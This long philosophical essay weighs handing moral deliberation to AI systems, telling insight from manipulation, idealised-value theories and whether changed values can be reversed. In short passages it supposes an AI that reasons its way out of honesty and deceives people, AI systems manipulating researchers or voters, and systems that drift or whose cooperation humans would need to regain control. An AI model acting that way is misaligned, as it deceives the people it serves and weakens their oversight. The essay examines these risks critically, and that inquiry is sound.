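Bentham's Bulldog thinks current AI systems lack stable preferences. The harder problem is judging whether a system has changed its preferences for good reasons. People who disagree with the change may not be able to follow the reasons, and the system will judge those reasons by its own standards.

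### Two ways to train a philosopher

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog estimates about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The estimate doesn't cover when this might happen or whether handing deliberation to a particular system would succeed. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks AI systems would probably get closer to the right answers than humans, even if they never fully reached them. One reason for optimism is that people seem to have learned some philosophical truths even though evolution selected them for reproduction, while developers could aim directly for philosophical skill.

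One way to train AI systems to deliberate for us is an escalating ladder, in which philosophers grade the first systems and each generation then grades the next. Bentham's Bulldog grants that at some level graders might no longer recognise philosophy better than their own. As a check, developers could train several separate lines of AI philosophers and trust the conclusions on which they agree.

Agreement among AI systems, as among human readers, is weaker evidence if they share their mistakes. Suppose three systems each answer 70% of yes-or-no moral questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three will agree on 37% of the questions and be right about 93% of those. If they learned the same errors from the same human writing, they will always agree but still be right only 70% of the time.

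The ladder also begins with philosophers' approval, so training can reward systems for merely seeming right. A proposal from the researcher Carl Shulman avoids this problem, and Bentham's Bulldog considers it arguably more promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of rules for reasoning. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another favours simple general theories. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then put the philosophical questions to those that did best.

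Shulman's test should eliminate careless and biased reasoners, which would be a large gain. But it can't distinguish between systems that reason equally well about physics and differ only in their moral starting points. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that ethics may depend on having the right starting intuitions and suggests combining the views of several of the best systems.

Even when one constitution does better than another, the reason for its success may not apply to ethics. A system that relies on hunches might forecast elections very well because thousands of past results have corrected them, but nothing comparable has corrected its hunches about how many people should live in a distant galaxy.

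### Reflection that people would endorse

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, worries that AI systems might reflect skilfully but in a way that people would reject. He sees much of philosophy as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, someone who asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments may find several ways to extend our moral practices, none objectively correct. People may still care which way an AI chooses, because they want the extension to be their own.

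Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like philosophy", the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be capable of this and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. An AI might begin with a concept of honesty slightly different from ours and refine it slightly differently. It could behave well in every ordinary case and depart from our concept only in strange ones, where people would find this hardest to notice. In a footnote, Carlsmith imagines an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that honesty is misguided or outweighed, and begins to deceive people.

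In reply to a related worry, Bentham's Bulldog argues that if there are moral facts, we should follow them even if they seem alien, and that if there are none, AI systems can pursue an improved compromise between human values. To find out whether there are moral facts, people would ask AI systems that had already shown philosophical skill. But the imagined AI that reasoned its way out of honesty might also seem skilled, and its answer would be no more trustworthy than its other statements.

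Carlsmith doesn't think AI systems have to do philosophy perfectly. People often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster, so he worries mainly about errors that would put us permanently on the wrong path. His main example is manipulation. A superintelligence that wants to respect people's autonomy would constantly face cases that existing ideas about manipulation don't cover. It could ask people what they consider manipulative, but it might foresee that the wording of the question could reverse their answer. This problem can't wait until AI systems have helped to solve the others, because a system could manipulate the researchers it was helping.

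A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that human-like philosophy is also an unclear target, because people disagree so much that many human ways of doing philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to impose one tradition on everyone, reproduce the whole range of disagreement, or find some compromise, and the commenter likes none of these options.

### Questions that take years to check

Redwood Research expects to rely on AI systems for philosophically loaded work, but acknowledges that this work would be hard to check. In philosophy, unlike in many other fields, people can't get a highly accurate verdict simply by spending much more effort. Checking an AI project equivalent to several years of human work may take people years, or at least many months. Meanwhile, thousands of AI systems, each working at perhaps fifty times human speed, could do the equivalent of a decade or two of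 work within months.

Redwood Research suggests some partial tests. Developers could train AI systems with deliberately weak supervision, examine the results with better supervision, and estimate how far good behaviour extends beyond what the original supervisors could check. They could test whether a system can reproduce unpublished conceptual research, whose answers it can't have learned in training. They could also run a trial a fifth as long as the real project. These tests would give some evidence of sound reasoning, but where they rely on human judgement, a system might do well by learning human errors. Redwood Research thinks researchers could get some evidence about this from how behaviour changes with the level of supervision.

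Redwood Research thinks that deferring to AI systems can be reasonable even when experts disagree. It names four people whose views on AI differ enormously, including Shah and Kokotajlo, and says that AI systems with judgement comparable to any of theirs would probably be good enough to keep the risk moderately low. This is plausible if the job is to manage the dangers of AI while humans keep control of long-run questions of value, as Redwood Research intends. It is much less reassuring for the job that Bentham's Bulldog has in mind. Two careful reasoners might manage the same dangers about equally well, but one may be a totalist and the other may consider the totalist's ideal world worse than nothing.

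### AI deliberators can change too

An argument can change an AI system's standards along with its values, and the system may then approve of the change, as a human convert would. Redwood Research warns that a society of AI systems could become deluded, form echo chambers or drift from its original aims over a long project. It hopes that a variety of systems could watch one another, but this works only if drift doesn't affect many of them at once or spread between them. Copies of one model may be especially vulnerable, because an argument that persuades one copy is likely to persuade the rest.

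AI systems also have advantages over human deliberators. Developers can save a copy of a system before it encounters an argument. A changed Maria would never ask the clinic to restore her earlier self, but developers can restore an AI without its agreement, as long as they still control it. They can also show an argument to some copies and withhold it from others. Carlsmith recommends experiments in which AI systems reflect on their values and perhaps modify themselves in a contained setting, so that researchers can see how the systems change.

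Developers who save copies of an AI system always have an equivalent of the convert's relative, so they can detect a change much more easily. But somebody still has to decide whether the change was an improvement. The saved copy is in the same position as Bob's group, since it can't assess the argument without reading it, and reading it may change the copy too. If people decide instead, they have to read the argument themselves or trust one of the copies.

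Another option is to stop some values from changing. Redwood Research wants AI systems to keep their core properties even after long reflection, including their willingness to accept human correction, whereas Bentham's Bulldog wants systems that sometimes change their priorities because of moral arguments. Developers could try to keep honesty and openness to correction fixed while letting other values change. That seems sensible, but the people correcting the systems would have the final say, so it would again matter whether an argument could corrupt those people.

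### People still have to agree

Bentham's Bulldog expects people to ignore much of the moral advice that AI systems give. Many people conclude that eating meat is wrong and go on eating it, so they would probably ignore advice to use the resources of space in some counterintuitive way. Bentham's Bulldog therefore opposes a permanent human veto, comparing it to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But people can't check whether an AI is right about population ethics the way even a beginner can see that Carlsen wins his games.

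If people do ignore strange moral arguments, AI-written philosophy is also less likely to corrupt them. This weakens the case for shielding the general public from it, but not the case for shielding a small committee of people who take arguments seriously.

Without the veto, much more depends on the initial decision to hand off. One route Bentham's Bulldog favours is giving political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. Before the AI philosophers took charge, voters would have to settle how many votes a copied mind should have. They would probably hear arguments about it from AI systems that stood to gain the votes.

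A deal could reduce how much people have to accept by letting ordinary human values govern the solar system and applying the conclusions of AI systems only to distant space. Bentham's Bulldog admits that even this deal might horrify people if the best use of space turned out to be a vast population with lives barely worth living.

Bentham's Bulldog would also like an early handoff to be reversible, through a legal process that lets humans take back control. But people would use that process only if they could tell that something had gone wrong, and most of their information might come from the AI systems in charge. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that it is safer for humans to hold power that may later pass to AI than for AI to hold power that may later return to humans. But humans who keep power can hand it over once they trust the systems, and after that they may need the systems' cooperation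 to get it back.

This disagreement became public in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. But Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

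*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

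Moral philosophy is hard to place on either side of Amodei's distinction. Working out what people owe to wild animals looks like a task, but an AI that also puts its answer into effect for everyone is governing. Amodei also said society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. Bentham's Bulldog, by contrast, finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results.

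Someone who agrees with Amodei on this could accept that an AI would make better decisions and still refuse to let it govern. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, made a religious version of this objection to Mills's outlet, Axios, saying that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". A record of good decisions would not answer that objection, so supporters of handoff would have to change what people like Moore value to win their consent. AI systems would probably write many of the arguments.

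## Can insight be told apart from manipulation?

Suppose someone who shares Moore's view reads a few of those arguments and comes to support government by AI. She may have understood something she had missed, or the arguments may have persuaded her for reasons that had little to do with whether they were right. Manipulation is influence that changes a person's beliefs or values by bypassing or misusing their reasoning, while insight is a change that comes from understanding something better. Applying these definitions requires knowing what counts as misusing someone's reasoning, and people who hold the old values often disagree about that with people who hold the new ones.

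### The egoist novel

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a case with none of the usual signs of manipulation. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that a certain novel regularly convinces its readers to become egoists, who ultimately care only about their own lives. She also learns, to her dismay, that it would convince her. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. Before reading it, she is inclined to call its effect brainwashing. Afterwards, she would say it had shown her a more compelling way to live, so her change of values would be self-endorsing.

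He adds a case that Carl Shulman suggested. People who spend time in a bliss-inducing machine come to regard that time as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. The signals are of the same kind as those that come with travel, good food or romantic love. These people may have an addiction they endorse, or they may have found out how good the experience is.

Idealising subjectivism is a theory of value that might settle such cases. It holds that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealising procedure. The attitudes could be desires, judgements or commitments, and the procedure could include learning all the relevant facts, imagining them vividly and resolving contradictions. The "because" means that her idealised attitudes make the thing valuable, rather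 than revealing a value it already had.

The theory appeals to people who doubt that there are moral facts but still think they can be wrong about what to value. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a simple robot with no feelings. In another, Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a piano, although he knows that giving the money to a malaria charity would probably save several lives. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give it. According to the theory, both men are making a mistake, but only Alfred has a fact wrong. To call Denny's choice a mistake, one has to decide that what he would choose after imagining those lives vividly has authority over what he chooses now.

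Nora has the same difficulty. If the idealising procedure includes reading the novel, egoism may be right for her and her altruism a mistake, but if it doesn't, her altruism need not be a mistake. To apply the theory, someone must first specify the procedure. That means deciding whether a good procedure includes reading the novel, which is what Nora wanted to know.

### A self who knows everything

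To avoid favouring any particular values, the procedure could include all information. Nora should then value whatever she would want after reading every book, including this novel and everything anyone could write against it. Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and other philosophers developed theories of this kind about what is good for a person. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that these theories are unworkable.

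*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by the blogger crazy88 and a co-author, sets out an argument that starts from two claims: people can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, someone who has kissed many people can no longer find out what a first kiss would have been like for her. An idealised Nora might avoid this bias by forgetting each life before starting the next, then recovering all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it, and the process might drive her insane. She might also see her ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the ordinary Nora would be better off dead.

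Sobel also objected that there would be too many voices. Nora's outlook changes over time, so the idealised version of her at thirty and the one at fifty may give conflicting advice. Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). People take in information through their own characters and from their own points of view. A being who could appreciate every possible life from the inside would need a very different character from Nora's, and it is unclear why Nora should accept that being's verdict.

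Suppose one idealised Nora reads the novel at nineteen and another reads it at forty, after twenty years of work with refugees. By the end, both know the same facts, but one may be an egoist and the other an altruist. Adding more facts won't settle which of them to follow.

There are some good replies. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's paper, points out that his argument seems to need an idealised judge who never errs, and that probably no moral system could meet this demand. crazy88 and the co-author similarly distinguish a theory that defines what is valuable, which has to give a clear answer in every case, from a method that only estimates it. To estimate it, they suggest simulating many versions of a person, who start from different times in her life and develop along different paths, and letting them reach a decision by voting and trading. But someone has to choose which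 versions get a vote, and if most of Nora's possible lives would drive her insane, a random selection would produce what they call "a vote by the mad".

An all-knowing Nora would also hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with "full information" as a being with a brain the size of a galaxy, and calls him galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of complicated patterns of light bouncing between tiny, mirror-like machines. They compute something humans have no concept for. He says it is kind of like happiness, but the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is "no". The ordinary Joe could create either this world or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe tells him very seriously that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake.

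By hypothesis, the ordinary Joe would agree if he went through the procedure that produced galaxy Joe, but it is unclear how much weight that should have. One could also ask what an ant would want if it had full information, but the answer would tell us more about the being that had replaced the ant than about the ant. People deciding whether to put down an old dog don't ask what the dog would want if it became all-knowing. If humans should be treated differently, the reason needs to be explained.

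Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, limits what such an adviser could recommend. A fully informed self can't reasonably want someone to have a desire that would be irrational for her, or one she has no rational way to acquire. What the adviser can recommend therefore depends on what it can reliably convey to her. Galaxy Joe can convey almost nothing about his machines, so on this account he has little basis for telling the ordinary Joe to want them. An AI system that reached a strange moral conclusion would be in a similar position with a human committee. The system might still be right, but the committee would have to trust it without understanding it.

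### Why idealise at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why subjectivists should consult an improved version of anyone. Someone who wants to know the time has a good reason to charge her watch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and she would have no such reason. Similarly, people who believe in independent moral facts can say that a calm, well-informed Nora is more likely to detect them. Subjectivists can't give this explanation, because they think Nora's attitudes create her values. Her actual desires often point to things that plainly won't benefit her, but if subjectivists use her idealised desires instead, they seem to be adjusting the theory to get answers they already accepted on other grounds.

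Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends subjectivism, although he had attacked full-information theories fifteen years earlier. Researchers who want to know someone's favourite ice cream let her clean her palate between flavours and vary the order in which she tastes them, so that she responds to each flavour itself instead of to the toothpaste she used that morning. They can do this without knowing or caring which flavour will win. Similarly, someone who wants an option because she has a false picture of it wants the option as she imagines it. Her informed desires are more truly desires for the option itself, so a subjectivist has a reason to prefer them. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

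Sobel's reason for idealising helps Nora somewhat. If she had assumed that egoists are lonely and the novel accurately shows that many aren't, it has corrected her picture of one option. But it has corrected nothing if her picture was already accurate and the novel just makes strangers' suffering seem less important. Most persuasive novels probably both correct the reader's picture and change what seems important. A novel can also be truthful in every sentence while leaving out the people Nora would stop helping. An accurate forecast would have to include them, so she has some reason to distrust a change that depends on their absence.

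This no longer helps when she has an accurate picture of everyone's lives and still has to decide how much each of them matters. Sobel writes about what is good for a person, so it is natural for him to ask what a life would be like for her, though he thinks the argument extends to reasons for action. The questions that handoff plans postpone are mostly about other people and beings who may never exist. Knowing exactly what those beings' lives would be like doesn't settle whether creating them would be good.

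### Deciding whether to be changed

Nora still has to decide whether to open the book. In *Opting*, written in the 1980s, Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a class of decisions that change the person making them so deeply that ordinary decision theory may not apply. A person who is "opting" knows that her choice will transform her core beliefs and desires and that she can't go back. Ullmann-Margalit later called this "a gamble on one's future self" (*Big Decisions*, 2006, quoted in Ben-Menahem, *Changing one's mind*, 2020). The option the person rejects also stays with her, and she later measures her life against it. Afterwards she has a new "rationality base", the beliefs and desires that determine which choices are rational for her. Nora's present rationality base probably counts against reading the novel, while her later one would count in favour, and she has no third one from which to compare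 them.

Ullmann-Margalit did not conclude that people who opt are mad. She thought they can reasonably break the decision into smaller, reversible steps where possible, as when a couple live together before they marry. Nora could read a critic's summary of the novel, talk to some of its converts, wait a month and then try one chapter. But Ullmann-Margalit also described "drifting", in which people make a series of small decisions and end up locked into a career or marriage they never definitely chose. Someone who reads a dangerous argument one chapter at a time could drift this way. Small steps help only if Nora can still turn back after each one, and if she compares herself with who she was before she started, not just with who she was a chapter earlier.

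Ben-Menahem accepts that people often make big decisions without sufficient reasons, but thinks they can have reasons to change their basic norms. The argument that they can't treats those norms as the axioms of a deductive system, but people's beliefs aren't structured that way. People can revise a norm as scientists revise a theory, because it turns out to have consequences they can't accept. If Nora was appalled to find that her new egoism implied she should abandon a sick friend, she would have a reason to reconsider it. Ben-Menahem grants that finding a result disagreeable is itself a normative judgement. So this check works only if the novel has left some of Nora's old reactions intact.

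L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that teach someone what they are like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and also change her core preferences. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, uses the example of choosing whether to become a vampire. A friend who has become one says that it is wonderful and that nobody can understand why beforehand. His testimony is weak evidence, since the bite may have distorted his desires. Paul's more realistic example is having a first child. In both cases, people can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each future and comparing them.

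According to Bykvist's (2015) review of *Transformative Experience*, Paul answers that such a choice can be rational only if the person values discovering what the experience is like, whether it turns out good or bad. Nora could therefore read the novel rationally if she cared enough about finding out how the world looks to an egoist. This answer is less helpful to a committee deciding about the universe, because any harm from its members' discoveries would fall on other people.

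Arguments also differ from Paul's main examples. She mentions reading a new kind of book as normally trivial, since a reader who dislikes it can move on. Nora also knows a good deal about the novel's effect because she can talk to its readers, but their experience may not predict hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a relevant argument from Sarah Moss. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, a woman who may decline one doesn't know that her own chance is a half. Likewise, if an AI system wrote an essay specially for Nora, she could learn little about its likely effect on her from statistics about ordinary readers.

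Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is more hopeful about reasoned change. It is about people who work towards a value they don't yet fully have. A student who takes a class in classical music may want to love it, though for now she finds much of it dull. She can't yet give the full reason for listening, because only someone who loves music can properly appreciate that reason. But she can act on a partial grasp of it, knowing that it is partial. She does much of the work of becoming her later self, so that self does not simply replace her.

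On this account, Nora would have a good reason to read a difficult defence of caring about insects if she already suspected that insects mattered and wanted to understand why. She has no such reason to read the egoist novel, because she isn't trying to become an egoist. Following Callard, deliberators can usefully ask whether a change continues something they were already trying to do. But a sect can also recruit people who are trying to become wiser, and some of the most important arguments reach people who weren't looking for them, such as the slave-owners of 1780, few of whom aspired to become abolitionists.

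In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that someone whose values will change should choose by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Suppose that if Nora doesn't read the novel, she will keep her values and rate her life at 8. If she reads it, she will live as an egoist. Her altruistic self rates that life at 2, while her egoistic self rates it at 9. With a weight of *w* on the altruistic self, reading is better if

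2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) > 8,

which holds only when *w* is below about 14%. The method gives neither self a veto, which seems fair when someone expects to change for ordinary reasons, such as growing older. It requires a common scale for the two selves' ratings, and the result depends heavily on the weights.

Under this method, a persuader also gains by producing enthusiasm. If the novel left Nora so delighted with her new values that she rated the egoistic life at 30, reading would be better for any *w* below about 79%. Averaging alone treats enthusiasm that comes from insight the same as the enthusiasm of someone who has just left a bliss machine. To use Pettigrew's method on persuasive arguments, Nora would first need to know whether a future self deserved its full weight, which again depends on how that self came about.

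### Six tests

Nora might look for a test that she could apply to the novel without first deciding whether egoism is right. She could ask whether its method would have worked with any message, but this test would pass some dangerous messages and reject some of the attachments that people value most. The test has some appeal because a pattern of pixels that could make its viewers believe anything would be a dubious source of values, and so would an orator with the same power. But the egoist novel passes, since its effect depends on what it says, and Carlsmith worries about ideas that take people over precisely because of their content. He also notes that people become attached to their home towns and families almost regardless of what these are like, and few would call that manipulation.

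Another test is whether Nora approves of the change beforehand. Her answer depends on whether she is asked about the method or the result, because she approves of reading truthful novels in general but disapproves of becoming an egoist. If her views about methods take priority, she should read the book and accept the result, but if her views about results do, she can never change her mind about anything important. Carlsmith sees no good reason why attitudes about procedures should automatically override other attitudes, and thinks people can reasonably reject a procedure because it would make them give up something they cherish. People can also approve of terrible methods in advance, out of carelessness or curiosity. Requiring prior approval protects people from some changes they would have hated, but it also keeps them from correcting their existing mistakes.

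Nora will approve of the change afterwards, but her later approval is far too easy a test. A process that turned her into someone who cared only about making paperclips would probably pass it too, since that person would be glad of the change. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He expects that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an absolutely great idea, and he doesn't want anyone to treat that prediction as a reason to give him heroin. Later disapproval is more informative. If most of the novel's readers regret their egoism within a year, something has probably gone wrong. But regret can also mislead, as when someone becomes convinced that she should give away most of her income and wishes she had never heard the argument.

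The result may also depend on the order in which Nora meets the arguments. Suppose researchers give 200 altruists the novel and an equally good book about refugees. Of the hundred who read the novel first, 80 end up as egoists, compared with 30 of the hundred who read the book about refugees first. The final values of at least half the readers would then depend partly on the reading order, which suggests that the novel didn't simply reveal what they already valued. But much ordinary growth also depends on order. People choose careers and philosophies because of whom they met first, and a student may understand a proof only after learning some algebra. And a flawed idea may win in any order, as it could with the 1,000 models of Fred.

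Nora could also find out how the novel persuaded her and see whether her new values survive the discovery. Suppose a critic shows her that every generous character in it is a bore and every selfish one is witty, and that readers don't become egoists when an editor removes the jokes. If Nora then returns to her old values, the jokes probably persuaded her where reasons should have. This test is among the better ones, because manipulation often depends on people not noticing it. But some bad changes will survive it because they also change the person's standards, so Nora may answer that the jokes helped her see the truth. The test will also reject some good changes. A man who gives to famine relief because of a photograph may stop when he learns that the charity chose it from 500 others for its effect on donors, although the child in it was just as hungry as he thought. The critic's explanation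 is also persuasion, and an AI system could write one to undermine whichever change it targeted.

Finally, Nora could ask whether the same method could have produced the opposite view. This differs from asking whether any message would have worked, because the novelist may write a completely different book for the opposite view. If equally skilled novelists could turn egoists into altruists just as easily, a novel's success in persuading people is little evidence of which view is right. Suppose Nora initially thinks egoism has a 50% chance of being correct. If novelists could write a persuasive novel 90% of the time whether or not the view was correct, being persuaded by a novel favoring egoism should leave her at 50%. If they could do it 90% of the time for a correct view but only 30% of the time for an incorrect one, being persuaded should take her to 75%.

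This test is especially useful for AI systems that will argue for any side on request, and people can run it before anyone reads the argument. But it evaluates the method rather than the argument. Lawyers use the same methods for both sides of a case, and one side may still have a conclusive argument. Philosophers have argued well for opposite conclusions on nearly every major question, so a strict version of the test would rule out most of philosophy. The test also misses manipulation that works in only one direction. Heroin, for example, passes because it makes people love heroin but can't make them indifferent to it.

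The tests work better as evidence of manipulation than as definitions of it. However manipulation is defined, a deliberator should give little weight to a change that depends on the order of the arguments, disappears once people understand how it happened and comes from a system that can argue equally well for the opposite. But a system that searches for arguments that pass the tests could still get past any combination of them. So it also helps to ask someone who hasn't changed, like the convert's relative. Such a person may be better placed than Nora to judge the defence of the jokes.

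### If there are moral facts, and if there aren't

Moral realists believe that some things are right or valuable regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. For a realist, Nora's question has an answer, because the novel misled her if altruism is correct and corrected her if egoism is. Realists can also explain why the tests matter. A method that works for any message, or produces opposite views equally easily, is unlikely to lead people to the moral facts.

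But moral opinions are much harder to check than a watch, so realism implies that Nora's question has an answer but doesn't give her a way to find it. She might also get the right values through a bad process. If egoism were true, a drug that made people egoists would correct their values without giving them any understanding. A realist who cares mainly about the right outcome could welcome the drug, but someone who thinks people should reach moral truth through their own reasoning would still object.

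Anti-realists deny that there are independent moral facts, so they can't define manipulation as whatever leads people away from those facts. Idealising subjectivists have to distinguish good changes from bad ones by the procedure that produces them, and Carlsmith finds problems with every way of choosing that procedure. Requiring full information leaves too much open. If Nora's actual attitudes determine the right procedure, she can't be mistaken about it, although people do seem to make such mistakes. If her idealised attitudes determine it, the account is circular, because idealising them already requires a procedure. There is also no obvious limit to how much deliberation the procedure should include. Nora could have ten copies of herself think about each step for a thousand years before she takes it, or a hundred copies for a billion years.

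Many procedures might lead to the same values, in which case it wouldn't matter much which one Nora chose. Even if they don't, nearly all of them may lead to some of the same conclusions. Hardly any plausible version of Nora will want to spend her life eating bricks or torturing cats, so if an argument led her to do either, it would have misled her by almost any standard. Anti-realists can therefore recognise some extreme cases of manipulation. Cases like the egoist novel are harder, because plausible versions of Nora may disagree about egoism.

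Carlsmith responds that people have to create their values partly by choosing them. On his view, Nora's possible selves are advisers, and she decides how far to trust each one. He imagines a ghostly version of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time but is not much cleverer than he is. He would trust this ghost a great deal. If it copied itself, altered its mind and built a civilisation, he would trust the results less as they became harder to recognise. Eventually the question of whether the ghosts had gone wrong would fade, and deferring to them would be more like making a choice than discovering an answer.

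Some anti-realists might still think that everyone should read everything. If different ways of reflecting lead to the same values, people who refuse to reflect will miss them. If they lead to different values, no result is better than another and nothing is lost. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replies that this works only for people whose values are still largely undefined. Someone with firm convictions can lose something she thinks worth fighting for, in exchange for the rather arbitrary result of a procedure she doesn't understand well. So an anti-realist committee might sensibly let its members keep some commitments away from AI-written arguments while exposing the views they are unsure about. A realist would find this harder to justify, since a firm commitment can be false.

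If there are moral facts, the case for open exposure is stronger, provided that good arguments tend to lead people towards those facts. The case for deferring to AI systems is also stronger if they can find the facts more reliably than people can. Corruption is worse too, because the corrupted person has missed something that mattered. If there are no moral facts, people's present values have a stronger claim to protection, but there may be no answer to whether a particular change was a corruption.

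The difference between realists and anti-realists is clearest when an AI system tells people what they would believe after ideal reflection. Metzinger's machine, for instance, bases its case against existence on values that people already hold. A realist who heard it would have to ask whether the conclusion was true. If Carlsmith is right, an anti-realist could accept that her idealised self would agree with the machine and still refuse to adopt that self's values. Her refusal would protect her from an argument she couldn't refute, even if the argument was a good one.

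## Can later reflection undo a change of values?

Some people will accept such an argument, and a few of them may want to reconsider years later. Three things could stop them from recovering their old values: they cannot unlearn the argument, they may not want to go back, and there may be nobody left who still holds the old values and could object.

### What learning erases

Even a perfectly rational person can't simply reverse what she has learned. If she updates by conditionalization, as Good's theorem assumes, learning something rules out every case in which it is false and scales up the probabilities of the remaining cases in proportion.

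Let *h* be the claim that fish feel pain, and *e* the claim that fish avoid places where something has hurt them. Ruth and Ines begin with different opinions, and both then become certain of *e*.

| | Ruth before | Ines before | Both after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* true, *e* true | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| *h* false, *e* true | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| *h* true, *e* false | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| *h* false, *e* false | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |

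Ruth starts 40% confident that fish feel pain and Ines starts 75% confident, but they end with identical beliefs. Nobody could tell from the last column who started where, because the update erased their opinions about the case in which *e* is false. If Ruth later hears that the researchers invented their results, she will need a record of her old opinions to recover them, because conditionalization never raises a probability from zero.

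She loses less if she never becomes certain. If the report leaves her 99% sure of *e*, then under the standard rule for uncertain evidence, her probabilities for *h* given *e* and for *h* given not-*e* stay the same. She can then recover all her old opinions by remembering only her earlier probability for *e*. But most people don't know their own probabilities this precisely, and a convert who learned from a record what she used to think would still have to want to think it again.

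### New concepts

Conditionalization also covers only claims that a person has already thought of. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe it as a conservative rule, under which people keep any opinion that the new information doesn't directly affect. They ask whether people can follow a similar rule when they meet a new concept, which philosophers call awareness growth. Their *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) points out that such growth always takes a person by surprise, because she can't control which possibilities she is unaware of.

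The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for these cases. If π₀ and π₁ are a person's probabilities before and after her awareness grows, then for any two events *E* and *F* that she could already describe,

π₁(*E*) / π₁(*F*) = π₀(*E*) / π₀(*F*).

Suppose Maria has never heard of copying minds. She thinks she has a 90% chance of surviving an operation and a 10% chance of dying. Then she learns of a third possibility, that the surgeons will destroy her body and build an exact copy, and she gives it 20%. The rule preserves the nine-to-one ratio between the old possibilities, so they now get 72% and 8%. If the surgeons later rule out copying, she returns to 90% and 10%.

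Her old probabilities can come back, but she is still aware of copying. The possibility used to have no probability at all because she had never considered it, whereas now she considers it and gives it zero. She can't deliberately remove the concept, since she would have to think of it to do so. She may also have noticed that she never knew what she meant by "surviving", and ruling out copying in her own case won't settle that question.

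Karni and Vierø also assume that a person's attitudes to risk stay the same as her awareness grows. This is reasonable for someone who discovers a new kind of investment, but it leaves out Maria's main problem, which is that the new concept may change how much she values the outcomes she already knew about.

Other theorists think even the probabilities needn't keep their old ratios. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, note that telling someone about a new concept can also give her information. If a surgeon mentions copying the day before the operation, Maria learns that it is possible and also that the surgeon thought it worth mentioning. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) adds a second step, in which the person conditions on whatever she learned along with the concept. Karni and Vierø's rule is the special case where this second step rules nothing out. When it rules something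 out, discarding the new concept no longer restores the old probabilities, and Maria is again in the same position as Ruth.

### Setting knowledge aside

A person would not need to unlearn an idea if she could reason as though she had never encountered it. Psychologists have tested whether people can set aside simple facts in this way.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) asked students in Israel to read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Each event had four possible outcomes. Some students read only the description, while others also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, which was false in most cases. In all 24 comparisons, students who thought they knew the outcome judged it more probable than the others did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff then asked 80 new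 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high, not significantly better than the earlier 10.8.

The supposed outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated, on a seven-point scale, the relevance of the fact that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who didn't know the outcome gave it an average of 4.28, those who had read that the British won gave it 5.78, and those who had read that the Gurkas won gave it 4.11. Students who were trying to ignore a British victory believed they would have seen the importance of this fact anyway. A convert who tries to reconstruct her old outlook could make the same mistake. She may remember her old conclusion correctly but judge it by the facts that now seem relevant, and wonder how she overlooked their importance.

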